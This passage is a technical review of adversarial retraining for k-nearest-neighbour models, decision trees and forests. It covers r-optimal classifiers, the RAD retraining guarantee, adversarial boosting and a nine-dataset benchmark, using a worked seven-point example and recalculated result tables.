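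The best compromise depends on the data. Yang and colleagues define it as the r-optimal classifier, where r is the attack radius, like ε. This classifier is built from one set of points per class, with the sets for different classes at least 2r apart. The sets are chosen to capture the largest possible share of cases whose class matches their set, and the classifier gives each set's label to everything within r of it. Yang and colleagues prove that no classifier has higher robust accuracy at radius r, using the midpoint argument to show that the points any classifier labels safely must also form sets at least 2r apart. With r = 0, the definition reduces to the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class at every point and has the highest possible clean accuracy.

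On the seven points with r = 0.10, the class 1 sample at 0.35 conflicts with the class 0 samples at 0.20 and 0.30. Leaving out the sample at 0.35 resolves both conflicts. Perturbed class 0 samples can then reach up to 0.40 and perturbed class 1 samples down to 0.60, so any single boundary between those values is r-optimal. The unretrained 3-NN model, with its boundary at 0.45, and the retrained one-split tree, with its boundary at 0.55, are both r-optimal.

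The most accurate classifier can be far less robust than others. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) describe data in which the more likely class alternates so quickly that an adversary can move any point into a region of either class. The Bayes classifier then has a robust accuracy of 0, while a model that always predicts the same class gets 1/2.

They also show that if the classes are more than 2r apart, k-NN converges to perfect robust accuracy as the data grow, even with k = 1 and no defence. This isn't true of every classifier that predicts from nearby data. Their counterexample is a histogram classifier, which repeatedly cuts space into equal boxes without regard to the labels, then takes a majority vote in each box and assigns a default label to empty ones. On two interleaved half-moons of points, robust accuracy rose towards 1 for 1-NN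 and settled near 0.5 for the histogram.

Adding perturbed samples to a 1-NN model can be harmless if they stay close enough to the originals. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, add randomly perturbed copies of each training sample, moved at most half the distance to the nearest sample of another class. They prove that, with enough data, 1-NN still reaches an error close to zero if each point has only one true class. A copy within that distance is closer to its original than to any sample of another class, so the 1-NN model already labels it correctly. Samples that fool the model must therefore lie outside that distance, so the guarantee does not cover adversarial retraining of 1-NN. Chowdhury and Urner also warn against using a single radius for all samples. If that radius is even slightly too large for the data, the most accurate and the most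 robust classifier may disagree on half of all cases.

### What more data does

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how the robustness of k-NN changes as the number of samples grows. They found that it depends on k and on whether the classes overlap. The classes do not overlap in regions where the probability of class 1, given a case's features, is 0 or 1. Away from the edges of these regions, k-NN becomes robust even with a fixed k.

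Where η is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1, the robustness radius of k-NN with fixed k shrinks to 0 as the training set grows. The proof divides the neighbourhood of x, however small, into many separate patches, each of which holds at least k samples once there is enough data. The k samples nearest to a patch's centre always have some chance of all belonging to the less likely class, and with enough patches this almost certainly happens in at least one. An attacker can then change the prediction by moving x to the centre of that patch.

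Suppose that 10% of cases near x belong to the less likely class. With k = 1, an attacker who can search 29 patches has a 95% chance of finding a bad one. With k = 3, the chance that a given patch is bad falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and the attacker needs about 3,000 patches for the same 95% chance. A larger k delays the problem, but for any fixed k it returns as the data grows.

As the training set grows, the clean accuracy of 1-NN converges to 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error any classifier could reach. With 10% label noise everywhere, that limit is 82%, while robust accuracy approaches 0, so clean accuracy does not reveal the loss of robustness. Adversarial retraining deliberately adds the kind of sample that causes this loss, a lone sample of one class among samples of the other.

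Wang and colleagues prove that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier if k is at least of the order of √(d n log n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of samples. With 10 features and 10,000 samples, that is about 960 neighbours before any constants, nearly a tenth of the data. They consider such a large k impractical and leave open whether it is necessary.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, gave a much lower figure for k, for a slightly different goal. Their goal is for k-NN to approach a classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur, and elsewhere uses the Bayes label of the nearest place where data occur. The safe region around each point then depends on the distance to the other class instead of a fixed radius. For this goal, k must grow faster than log n, which is about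 9 for 10,000 samples, and any such growth is enough as long as k shrinks toward zero as a share of the data. This is probably because the number of patches rises roughly in proportion to n, while the chance of a bad one falls exponentially with k.

Using more neighbours can also lower clean accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse classifiers that fit a simple function within each cell of a grid. When one class occupies only a narrow interval inside the other, a classifier can either erase the interval and lose clean accuracy, or keep it and leave the points near its edges open to attack. On the seven points, 3-NN erases the sample at 0.35 and 1-NN keeps it.

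They find that the cells should be wider than the attack radius r, by an amount that depends on how smoothly η changes. In the simplest case, where η changes at a bounded rate, the width should be at least on the order of √r, so cells should be around 0.1 wide for a radius of 0.01. In some cases, a classifier tuned for the best clean error cannot also reach the best robust error. The results concern grid cells, but choosing a larger k widens the area that a k-NN model averages over in much the same way.

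### Retrained 1-NN against a trimmed 1-NN

Because such a large k is impractical, Wang and colleagues propose keeping k = 1 and cleaning the data. For each training sample, their method checks whether a large group of surrounding neighbours agrees almost unanimously on a class. With the settings in their experiments and 2,000 samples, the group has about 157 members, and more than 95% of them must agree. The method keeps a sample if its label matches the class its neighbours agree on and the neighbours of every training sample within a chosen distance agree on that same class. It then removes as few of the other samples as possible so that no two samples of different classes are within that distance of each other, and runs ordinary 1-NN on the rest.

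They compared this with standard 1-NN and with two versions of adversarial retraining. One adds a perturbed copy of every training sample, made with the attack used in the test. The other adds copies from every attack in the experiment. They tuned the size of the perturbations on separate validation data to make the comparison fair to the retrained models. The data were 2,000 points from the two half-moons, 2,000 images of handwritten 1s and 7s with 784 pixels each, and 500 abalone, which the models classified by age from 7 physical measurements.

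The direct attack is computed afresh against the retrained model, moving a test sample towards the nearest sample of another class that the model stores. Another attack follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the neighbour vote. Against both, the trimmed 1-NN was more accurate than either retrained version on the half-moons and abalone datasets at every attack size. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Results were similar for attacks through substitute models, with the trimmed model again less accurate on the digits under small attacks when the substitute was a neural network.

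The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The exact attack by Yang and colleagues fooled an ordinary 1-NN on the same pair of digits with changes less than half as large as the direct attack needed, so the reported accuracies of all the models, retrained or trimmed, are probably too high. The ranking makes geometric sense because trimming widens the gap between classes and retraining fills it.

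### Plain 1-NN against adversarially trained networks

If retraining does so little for 1-NN, its robustness without retraining matters more. Hagai and Weiss compared it with neural networks trained by TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training that generates new adversarial examples at every step. They made 135 two-class tasks from three image collections: CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The attacker could either change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, as in the networks' training, or make any change whose Euclidean length was no greater than the largest possible under that per-pixel limit. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, with TRADES settings tuned separately for each task.

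| Images | Model | Clean | Per-pixel attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 92.7 | 73.4 | 27.9 |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6 | 79.4 | 85.4 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.9 | 97.1 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 97.0 | 79.1 | 2.1 |

The networks do better than 1-NN against the attack they were trained on, but worse against the other. Without the tuning, TRADES only matched 1-NN on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel attack, at 58.5%. Almost all of 69 published robust networks for CIFAR-10 did worse than 1-NN under the Euclidean attack.

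The outcome depends heavily on the size of the Euclidean attack. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 used by the public leaderboard for such attacks. On the two other datasets it was 8.4, enough to turn about 70 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white, which could erase much of a digit. Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that the allowed changes left the CIFAR-10 images recognisable, but they describe no such check for the other two datasets.

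The MNIST figures are also hard to reconcile with the geometry of 1-NN. If 99% of stored MNIST images withstand a Euclidean change of 8.4, as reported, nearly every image must be more than 16.8 from all images of the other digit. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical MNIST image has a Euclidean length of about 9, so two such images with no ink in common would be only about 13 apart. Unless the pixels were on a different scale from the attack, the true figure must be much lower. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this problem.

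Because their theory assumes separated classes, it predicts perfect robustness in the limit, whereas Wang and colleagues prove that there is none. Separation is a reasonable assumption for photographs of dogs and frogs, but much less so for fraud records, where two nearly identical transactions can have different labels. Even for images, Hagai and Weiss consider the clean accuracy of 1-NN on raw pixels too low to recommend it. They see it as a baseline that adversarial training should beat.

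Later work bears on this comparison only indirectly. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples. Without adversarial training, these models were up to 40 percentage points more robust than ordinarily trained networks on tasks with many classes, and on some data sets they came close to adversarially trained networks. For the typical clothing image, one such model was harder to fool than an adversarially trained fully connected network. The result did not hold for every data set or training budget, and the tests did not include k-NN. The comparison is also limited because kernel machines fit a weight for every stored sample, whereas in 1-NN a single added sample decides the label of its whole cell.

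## Repeating the attack and the retraining: the general guarantee and its limits

On the seven points, one round of retraining made the fully grown tree and the 1-NN model less robust. An obvious response is to keep attacking and retraining until the attacker finds nothing new. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called RAD and proved a guarantee for it in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They present RAD as a wrapper for any learning algorithm, which would include trees, forests and k-NN.

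### The algorithm and its guarantee

RAD assumes that only malicious samples change, as when a spammer rewords an email. It needs an attack, O, which takes a model and a malicious sample and returns the altered sample that the attacker would submit. If the attacker has nothing to gain, O returns the sample unchanged.

1. Train a model h on the current training set, which at first is the original data.
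2. Run O against h on every original malicious sample.
3. Add each result that the training set does not already contain, labelled malicious.
4. If step 3 added anything, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop and keep h.

The guarantee compares two quantities. The adversarial risk A(h) is the total loss on the training data after the attacker has responded to h:

A(h) = Σ loss(h(x), benign) over benign x + Σ loss(h(O(h, x)), malicious) over malicious x

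The retraining loss R(h) is the total loss of h on the final, enlarged training set, plus a penalty for model complexity. Adversarial risk includes the same penalty. The theorem states that, once RAD has stopped, R(h) is at least as large as the smallest adversarial risk that any model of that type could achieve. Training picks the model with the lowest R, so RAD minimises an upper bound on the best achievable adversarial risk.

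The proof starts from the last round, when the attack produced no new samples, so the training set already holds every attacked sample that O can make against the final model. For that model, R contains every term of A plus extra terms that cannot be negative, so its adversarial risk is at most its retraining loss. The best achievable adversarial risk is therefore also at most this loss, which is the lowest retraining loss of any model.

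The middle step is more useful in practice than the theorem. If RAD stops with a training loss near zero, O fails on nearly all the training samples, even if training does not find the best possible model. This matters for trees because they are usually grown greedily.

The guarantee holds only if RAD stops, which is certain only if the attack has finitely many possible outputs, as with yes-or-no features. In the experiments, RAD stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. The attack also has to return the best evasion, and always the same one when several are equally good. Removing added samples or giving them less weight breaks the proof. The theorem covers only the training samples, so it doesn't bound the errors on new ones.

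Li and colleagues prove a weaker version of the bound for attacks that search for a good evasion but may miss the best one. Their search changes one feature at a time from several random starting points, and the bound holds with high probability, with an allowance for attacks the search misses. With 1,000 malicious samples and a search that misses the best attack 1% of the time, their formula gives an allowance of about 19 errors at 95% confidence.

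This search can fail completely on trees and k-NN. With continuous features, it follows the derivative of the model's score, which is zero almost everywhere for these models, so it would return every sample unchanged. RAD would then stop at once without adding anything, and the guarantee would hold only against an attack that never succeeds.

### The classifiers in the experiments

Li and colleagues tested RAD on spam detection with the Enron emails and on handwritten digits. They used logistic regression, naive Bayes, neural networks and support vector machines, but did not test a tree, a forest or k-NN.

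On a version of the email data with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD performed almost as well as a method that minimises adversarial risk directly but cannot handle many more features. On larger versions, with 2,000 features for the emails and 784 for the digits, the retrained classifiers performed almost equally well whether the attacker's penalty for changing features was large or small. The ordinary classifiers did much worse when the penalty was small. On unattacked digits, retraining never made a classifier significantly worse and sometimes improved it.

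These classifiers fit data differently from trees and 1-NN. A linear SVM has a single flat boundary, so a low loss on attacked samples means that the boundary has moved to fit them. A 1-NN model or a fully grown tree has zero training error on whatever data it is trained on, unless identical samples carry different labels, so its training loss gives no information about robustness until RAD stops.

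### A second round on the seven points

After the first round, the fully grown tree and the 1-NN model classify all nine training samples correctly but can still be attacked. The attack in this example perturbs samples from both classes, but the proof works the same way.

In the second round, with ε = 0.10, the attacker can succeed on three of the original samples by moving each one exactly onto a stored sample of the other class. The class 0 sample at 0.20 can move to 0.25, where the first round stored a class 1 sample. The class 0 sample at 0.30 can move to 0.35, and the class 1 sample at 0.35 can move to 0.30. Adding the three moved samples brings the training set to 12, with one sample of each class at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. No threshold or distance can separate two samples at the same position, so every classifier now makes at least three training errors.

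The prediction at those positions depends on how the software breaks ties. A tree library may always pick the lower-numbered class, and a k-NN library may use whichever sample it stored first. The table covers both possibilities for an attacker who moves each sample to the nearest stored position where the model predicts the wrong class.

| Stage | Training samples | Training errors | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
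|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 7 | 0 | 7/7 | 5/7 |
| After round 1 | 9 | 0 | 7/7 | 4/7 |
| After round 2, ties go to class 0 | 12 | 3 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| After round 2, ties go to class 1 | 12 | 3 | 6/7 | 4/7 |
| After round 3, ties go to class 1 | 13 | 4 | 6/7 | 5/7 |

If ties go to class 0, the model predicts class 0 everywhere below 0.55. The attacker finds nothing new, and RAD stops at the highest robust accuracy possible for these points. If ties go to class 1, the attacker can still move the sample from 0.35 to 0.40, and RAD stops a round later with a single boundary at 0.225. Robust accuracy is then the same as before any retraining, and clean accuracy is lower.

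Both final models make the fewest training errors possible on their enlarged sets, and the theorem holds for both. The best achievable adversarial risk is one error, while their training losses are three and four. The bound is loose because it counts every copy of a sample separately. In the class 0 case, all three training errors are on versions of the sample at 0.35.

A one-split tree avoids the conflicts. After the first round moves its threshold to 0.55, the second attack finds no new adversarial examples, and RAD stops. In a forest, random bootstrap sampling settles each conflict. At a position that holds one sample of each class, about 35% of the trees draw the class 0 sample more often and another 35% draw the class 1 sample more often. These two groups roughly cancel out, so the vote depends on the remaining trees, which follow the tie rule or the neighbouring samples.

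An attack that stops just past the boundary lands between stored samples and avoids these collisions, but the rounds may then continue indefinitely. No model can protect both 0.30 and 0.35, so RAD cannot stop with zero training loss. A 1-NN model without conflicting samples always has zero training loss, so RAD keeps adding samples closer and closer together until it reaches the limits of numerical precision.

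Exact collisions can occur only when samples of different classes lie within 2ε of each other. They should be rare with many continuous features and much more common with yes-or-no features, which leave an attacker few positions to choose from.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues retrain boosted trees in rounds, a method they call adversarial boosting. In every round, they attacked all 11,876 training images, searching for the change that most lowered the model's score for the correct digit. The attack could change up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels by any amount, which they judged too few to turn a 2 into a 6. Each new tree was trained on the original images and only the latest altered copies.

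Test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, or from five errors to four on 1,990 test images. Since they also tuned the models on these images, this is best read as no measurable loss of clean accuracy from retraining. The hardened model was more robust to changes in a few pixels than any other model they tested. This may somewhat overstate its robustness, because the exact attack had not finished after a day and they report the best evasion it found in an hour.

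The choice of attack may explain why the model became easier to fool under the other three measures of change (the total change over all pixels, the Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel). Training on large changes to 28 pixels teaches a model not to depend on a few pixels, but it doesn't prevent thresholds close to the data on many others. A tiny change to every pixel can then cross many thresholds at once.

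Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. Boosting never revises a tree once it has built it, so the early trees do not learn from attacks on the later model and may be the final ensemble's weak point. When Chen and colleagues used robust splitting from the first tree onwards, on the same digits and with the same training settings, the average smallest per-pixel change that fooled the model rose from 0.064 to 0.315. They also trained against a different kind of change, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, also protect every tree from the start, choosing each one to minimise the ensemble's worst-case loss or an upper bound on it.

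A random forest refitted from scratch does not have the problem of early trees, because every tree is new and trains on about 63% of the attacked samples from all earlier rounds. Keeping the old trees and only adding new ones would bring the problem back.

Adversarial boosting does give protection when it uses a stronger attack. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) rebuilt it with an exhaustive search for the most damaging change and ran the same search against the finished models. Their attacker follows rules that assign a cost to each change. On census data, for example, a person can report up to 2,000 dollars more in capital gains or understate their education by one level. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

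In some cases, ordinary forests and boosted trees did little better than guessing when the attacker used half the maximum budget. At the full budget, adversarial boosting still had an AUC of 0.793 on the census data and 0.732 on wine quality. On credit-card defaults, its AUC had already dropped to 0.661 at half the maximum budget. Its accuracy there was 78.6%, barely above the 78% that a model would get by always predicting the larger class.

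Calzavara and colleagues object that adding samples makes the model minimise its average error over originals and attacked copies, which need not protect against the worst attack. RAD's theorem only partly resolves this objection. It bounds the adversarial risk, but on the seven points the bound was consistent with both the best robust accuracy and no improvement from retraining.

### How many attacked samples to add

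Repeated rounds also change the balance of the training set. RAD can add one new sample per malicious original in every round, so 20 rounds could leave 20 attacked samples for each original. Li and colleagues found that this did little harm to their classifiers. But in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (2024), Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth ran 20 rounds on SVMs with three kinds of boundary, using artificial, linearly separable data. They report that average clean error rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, and that the retrained models were still vulnerable to old attacks.

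The size of that loss is doubtful. Their plot of the retraining rounds covers accuracies of only about 0.3 to 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with a starting error of 0.02%. The attack could also move every feature by one standard deviation. With 100 features, that change has a Euclidean length of 10, equal to the distance they set between the classes, so attacked samples may have landed among genuine samples of the other class. Retraining would then face the same conflict as on the seven points. The SVM with a flat boundary kept its clean accuracy but gained little robustness, while the two SVMs with curved boundaries became more robust and lost clean accuracy.

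Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained Android malware detectors with attacked versions of 10% to 100% of the malware samples in each pass through the data. Using more attacked samples generally made the detectors more robust. The clean performance of a linear SVM fell markedly, while that of a neural network fell very little. Their decision tree lost a little clean performance with 10,000 sparse features and more with 379 dense ones. The researchers advise starting with a small share of attacked samples and raising it while monitoring both robustness and clean performance.

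The result for the tree carries over only loosely to ordinary trees. The tree tested was a soft tree of depth 5, trained by gradient descent, so its splits could shift gradually with each pass. Its robust accuracy was also erratic, going from 58.1% to 18.8% to 49.2% as the number of features that the training attack could change rose from 50 to 55 to 60.

In an ordinary tree, the ratio takes effect through sample counts. If, after the second round on the seven points, each original sample counts twice and each added one once, the originals outweigh the added samples at 0.30 and 0.35, where their labels conflict. The fully grown tree then regains its clean accuracy of 7/7, and its robust accuracy is 5/7 or 4/7, depending on how it breaks the remaining tie at 0.25. This weighting also removes the gain in robustness, and RAD's guarantee no longer applies.

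## A benchmark that retrained all three under strong attacks

Li and colleagues did not test RAD on trees or k-NN. Yang and colleagues put decision trees, random forests, 1-NN and 3-NN through one round of retraining on the same nine data sets, then ran new attacks on every retrained model. Retraining made the two k-NN models easier to fool on almost every data set. It made single trees modestly more robust and barely changed the forests' measured robustness, though the forest result relies on a weak attack.

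### Data, models and procedure

All nine data sets have two classes. They include credit applications, medical records, forest cover types, clothing photographs, handwritten digits and two artificial sets with only two features. Yang and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and used principal component analysis to reduce the images to 25 features. They held back 200 samples from each data set for testing, which left between 483 and 13,007 for training.

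Single trees and the trees in forests had a maximum depth of five and were split using entropy, which, like Gini impurity, is 0 for a node with one class and highest for an even mixture. Yang and colleagues' published code builds forests of 100 trees and uses a single random seed for the reported numbers.

The attacker's budget limits the change to each feature separately, but the k-NN models find neighbours by Euclidean distance. With 25 features, changing every feature by 0.07 moves a sample 0.35 in Euclidean distance. A 1-NN model can therefore be easy to fool with small changes per feature even when the nearest sample of another class looks far away.

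Retraining took one round and used perturbed samples no more than 0.3 from their originals. The score is the ratio introduced earlier, the average attack distance over 100 correctly classified test samples after a defence divided by the average before it.

### The region-based attack

If P₁, P₂ and so on are the regions into which a model divides feature space, the attack finds the nearest adversarial example to a sample x by solving

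min over regions Pᵢ with a different label from x of ( min over points z in Pᵢ of maxⱼ |zⱼ − xⱼ| )

Distance here means the largest change to any feature. The inner problem is a linear program that minimises t, subject to z lying in Pᵢ and no feature of z differing from its value in x by more than t. Such problems are quick to solve, so the running time depends mainly on the number of regions.

A leaf of a depth-five tree is a box with at most five constraints, and a tree has at most 32 leaves. In a 1-NN model, a point z lies in the cell of stored sample a, and not that of sample b, if

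2(b − a) · z ≤ |b|² − |a|²

This constraint is linear in z, and each cell needs one for every other stored sample. On the digits 1 and 7, each attacked sample requires about 6,500 linear programs with about 13,000 constraints each, so the exact attack is slow but feasible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) presents the same solution for 1-NN, measuring the distance from a sample to every cell of another class.

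On the same digits, a 3-NN model can have about 370 billion regions. A forest of 100 trees can have up to 32¹⁰⁰, although most are empty. For these two models Yang and colleagues used the approximate attack, which searches only regions that contain nearby training samples of another class.

Measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack is exact. Against undefended 1-NN models, the older method of pushing a sample towards the nearest one from another class needed changes 1.2 to 2.9 times as large as the exact attack did. For single trees, Papernot and colleagues' quick search needed changes up to five times as large as the exact attack did.

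### Distances before retraining

The table gives the average distance from each undefended model's test points to the nearest adversarial example that each attack found. The distances for 1-NN and single trees are exact. The last two columns give results for the same forests under two attacks, the region-based one and a black-box attack that uses only predicted labels.

| Data set | Features | Training samples | 1-NN | 3-NN | Tree | Forest, region-based | Forest, black-box |
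|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 14 | 490 | 0.151 | 0.278 | 0.070 | 0.446 | 0.364 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 483 | 0.137 | 0.204 | 0.255 | 0.383 | 0.451 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.214 | 0.233 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 568 | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.085 | 0.184 | 0.181 |
| T-shirts vs shirts | 25 | 12,000 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.188 | 0.206 |
| Dresses vs sandals | 25 | 12,000 | 0.075 | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.246 | 0.188 |
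| Fourclass | 2 | 662 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Half-moons | 2 | 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| Digits 1 vs 7 | 25 | 13,007 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The forest looks harder to fool than the single tree on every data set except Fourclass, and on most of them the required change is about twice as large or more. Some of that gap arises because the region-based attack on forests is not the strongest possible. The black-box attack found changes 18% smaller on the credit data and 24% smaller on dresses and sandals. The advantage of 3-NN over 1-NN may also come partly from a weak attack.

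The four models had similar clean accuracy. Averaged over the nine data sets, it was 87.4% for 1-NN, 88.9% for 3-NN, 87.1% for trees and 88.8% for forests.

### Scores after retraining

The next table gives the retraining scores. The last three rows are calculations from the published figures.

| Data set | 1-NN | 3-NN | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 0.68 | 2.36 | 1.07 |
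| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Forest cover type | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| T-shirts vs shirts | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Dresses vs sandals | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Half-moons | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| Digits 1 vs 7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Mean (calculated) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
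| Median (calculated) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Data sets above 1 (calculated) | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Yang and colleagues write that retraining usually scores below 1, which is true of 16 of the 18 k-NN results but only 6 of the 18 results for trees and forests. *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post about the benchmark, concludes that retraining "performs poorly for non-parametric methods". Its table covers 1-NN, 3-NN and forests on four of the data sets, leaving out single trees, where retraining did best.

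The k-NN losses are too consistent to put down to chance. If retraining were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time, and it occurred for both values of k. The test could also detect improvements, since adversarial pruning scored above 1 for every model on every data set.

The average for trees depends heavily on the credit data, without which it falls from 1.29 to 1.16. The credit result is also less impressive in absolute terms. A score of 2.36 raises the starting distance of 0.070 to about 0.165, still below the undefended forest's 0.364 on the same data under the stronger of the two attacks.

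The forest also scored above 1 on six data sets, but five of those scores are between 1.02 and 1.07. With 100 test samples and one random seed, gains that small could easily be noise. A split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about half the time.

### How far to trust the forest and 3-NN columns

Later work has tested the approximate attack. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) describe each region of an ensemble by a list of leaves, one per tree. Their attack starts from any input that fools the model. At each step it considers lists that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that still fool the model, and moves to the one closest to the original sample. It stops when no such change brings it closer. It can therefore reach regions that contain no training samples, which the approximate region-based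 attack never searches.

They ran both attacks on boosted trees, with and without robust splitting, and compared the results with the exact optimum. The scores below are calculated from their average distances.

| Data set | Exact, before → after | Exact score | Approximate, before → after | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 → 0.401 | 1.81 | 0.247 → 0.405 | 1.64 |
| Diabetes | 0.056 → 0.112 | 2.00 | 0.113 → 0.138 | 1.22 |
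| Digits 2 vs 6 | 0.065 → 0.313 | 4.82 | 0.963 → 0.671 | 0.70 |

On the digits, the defence made the model almost five times harder to fool, but the approximate attack would have made the defence look harmful. The attack overstates the distance much more for the fragile model than for the robust one, so the error does not cancel in their ratio. The distortion may well be smaller in the forest column, because these results are for boosted trees and the digits have 784 features, while Yang and colleagues used 25. Even so, retraining may have given the forests a real gain that the attack missed.

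Yang and colleagues considered optimal attacks on their forests infeasible, but they could probably have run an exact attack. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one took a third of a second per image on a forest of 1,000 trees of depth four, and 72 seconds per sample on the slowest forest. The diabetes forest that Zhang and colleagues tested, with 25 trees of depth eight, had an exact average distance of 0.103. This is much closer to the 0.085 of Yang and colleagues' single tree than to the 0.181 that the black-box attack found for Yang and colleagues' forest. The two forests differ in size and depth, so this only suggests that the advantage of forests over trees is smaller than it looks.

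For 3-NN, *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) introduced a search that expands outwards from the sample through neighbouring regions. On five of the same data sets, it found closer adversarial examples than the approximate region-based attack did. Their distances are Euclidean, so they can't be used to correct the table. It is unknown whether the table overstates the robustness of the retrained 3-NN more or less than that of the original. The exact 1-NN results changed in the same direction as the 3-NN results, so the loss for 3-NN is probably real.

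### Comparison with the geometric argument

The geometry of the three models explains the direction of most of these results, although the explanation that follows is inference because the benchmark did not test it.

As in the earlier example of a smallest-change attack, the added samples sit just across the model's boundary, and the limit of 0.3 only discards those that needed a larger change. On the seven points, this procedure adds three class 0 samples just above 0.325 and one class 1 sample just below it. The one-split tree's threshold again moves only to about 0.338, which gives a score of 0.99. A 1-NN model stores all four added samples, so its single boundary at 0.325 becomes three, at about 0.312, 0.325 and 0.338. This halves the distance from the two closest samples to the nearest boundary, from 0.025 to 0.0125, and the score is 0.95. Retraining on nearest adversarial examples thus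 does little for the tree and always adds boundaries near the samples that were already closest to the 1-NN model's boundary.

The depth limit probably protected the trees. With at most 32 leaves, a tree in the benchmark averages at least 15 original training samples per leaf, and over 400 on the largest data set. It can't give each added sample its own narrow band the way the fully grown tree did. The results don't cover retraining trees without a depth limit, which is the default in many libraries.

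The credit results are consistent with the earlier example in which retraining made a tree abandon a fragile feature. On the credit data, the undefended tree was easy to fool and the forest was not, as expected if the tree relied on one accurate but easily altered feature while the forest based its votes on many. Retraining helped the tree a great deal and the forest hardly at all. This explanation is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not report which features the trees used.

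Conflict between classes explains less of the damage to 1-NN than one would expect. Adversarial pruning at the same radius, 0.3, removes training samples until those of different classes are at least 0.6 apart, and no classifier can be robust at that radius on a larger share of the training set than the share that remains. Pruning removed 43% of the half-moon samples and 39% of the T-shirts and shirts, but only 7% of the credit data and 2% of the cancer data. If class conflict drove the damage, the half-moons should have suffered most, but they had the best 1-NN score, 1.05, while the credit data had one of the worst, 0.64. Perhaps the boundaries are already so close to the samples where classes crowd together that a few more make little difference. The number of features may matter too, since the two data sets with only two features had the two highest scores.

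### What the scores leave out

Yang and colleagues report clean accuracy for the undefended and pruned models but not the retrained ones, so the benchmark does not show how much clean accuracy any of the four models loses through retraining. Their plots of accuracy against attack size cover only undefended, pruned and robustly split models, so robust accuracy after retraining is also missing.

The score cannot replace either, because it averages only over samples that the model classifies correctly. A model that misclassifies its hardest samples removes them from the average and may look more robust. On the seven points, the one-split tree with its threshold at 0.55 misclassifies the sample at 0.35. The average distance over the other six samples is 0.300, up from 0.261 over all seven, which gives a score of 1.15. Counting the misclassified sample as a distance of zero lowers the score to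 0.99. The 3-NN model with one added sample at 0.25 is a worse case, because it scores 1.06 even though its robust accuracy drops from 6/7 to 4/7.

The trees that scored above 1 may therefore still have lost some clean accuracy. The k-NN scores below 1 are harder to dismiss, because dropping hard samples from the average would normally raise the score.

Yang and colleagues also retrained for only one round and at one limit, 0.3, although they varied the radius for pruning. They give no error ranges. A second round, a larger share of attacked samples or a different limit could make the tree and forest results better or worse.

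## Ethereum phishing detectors retrained on shifted features

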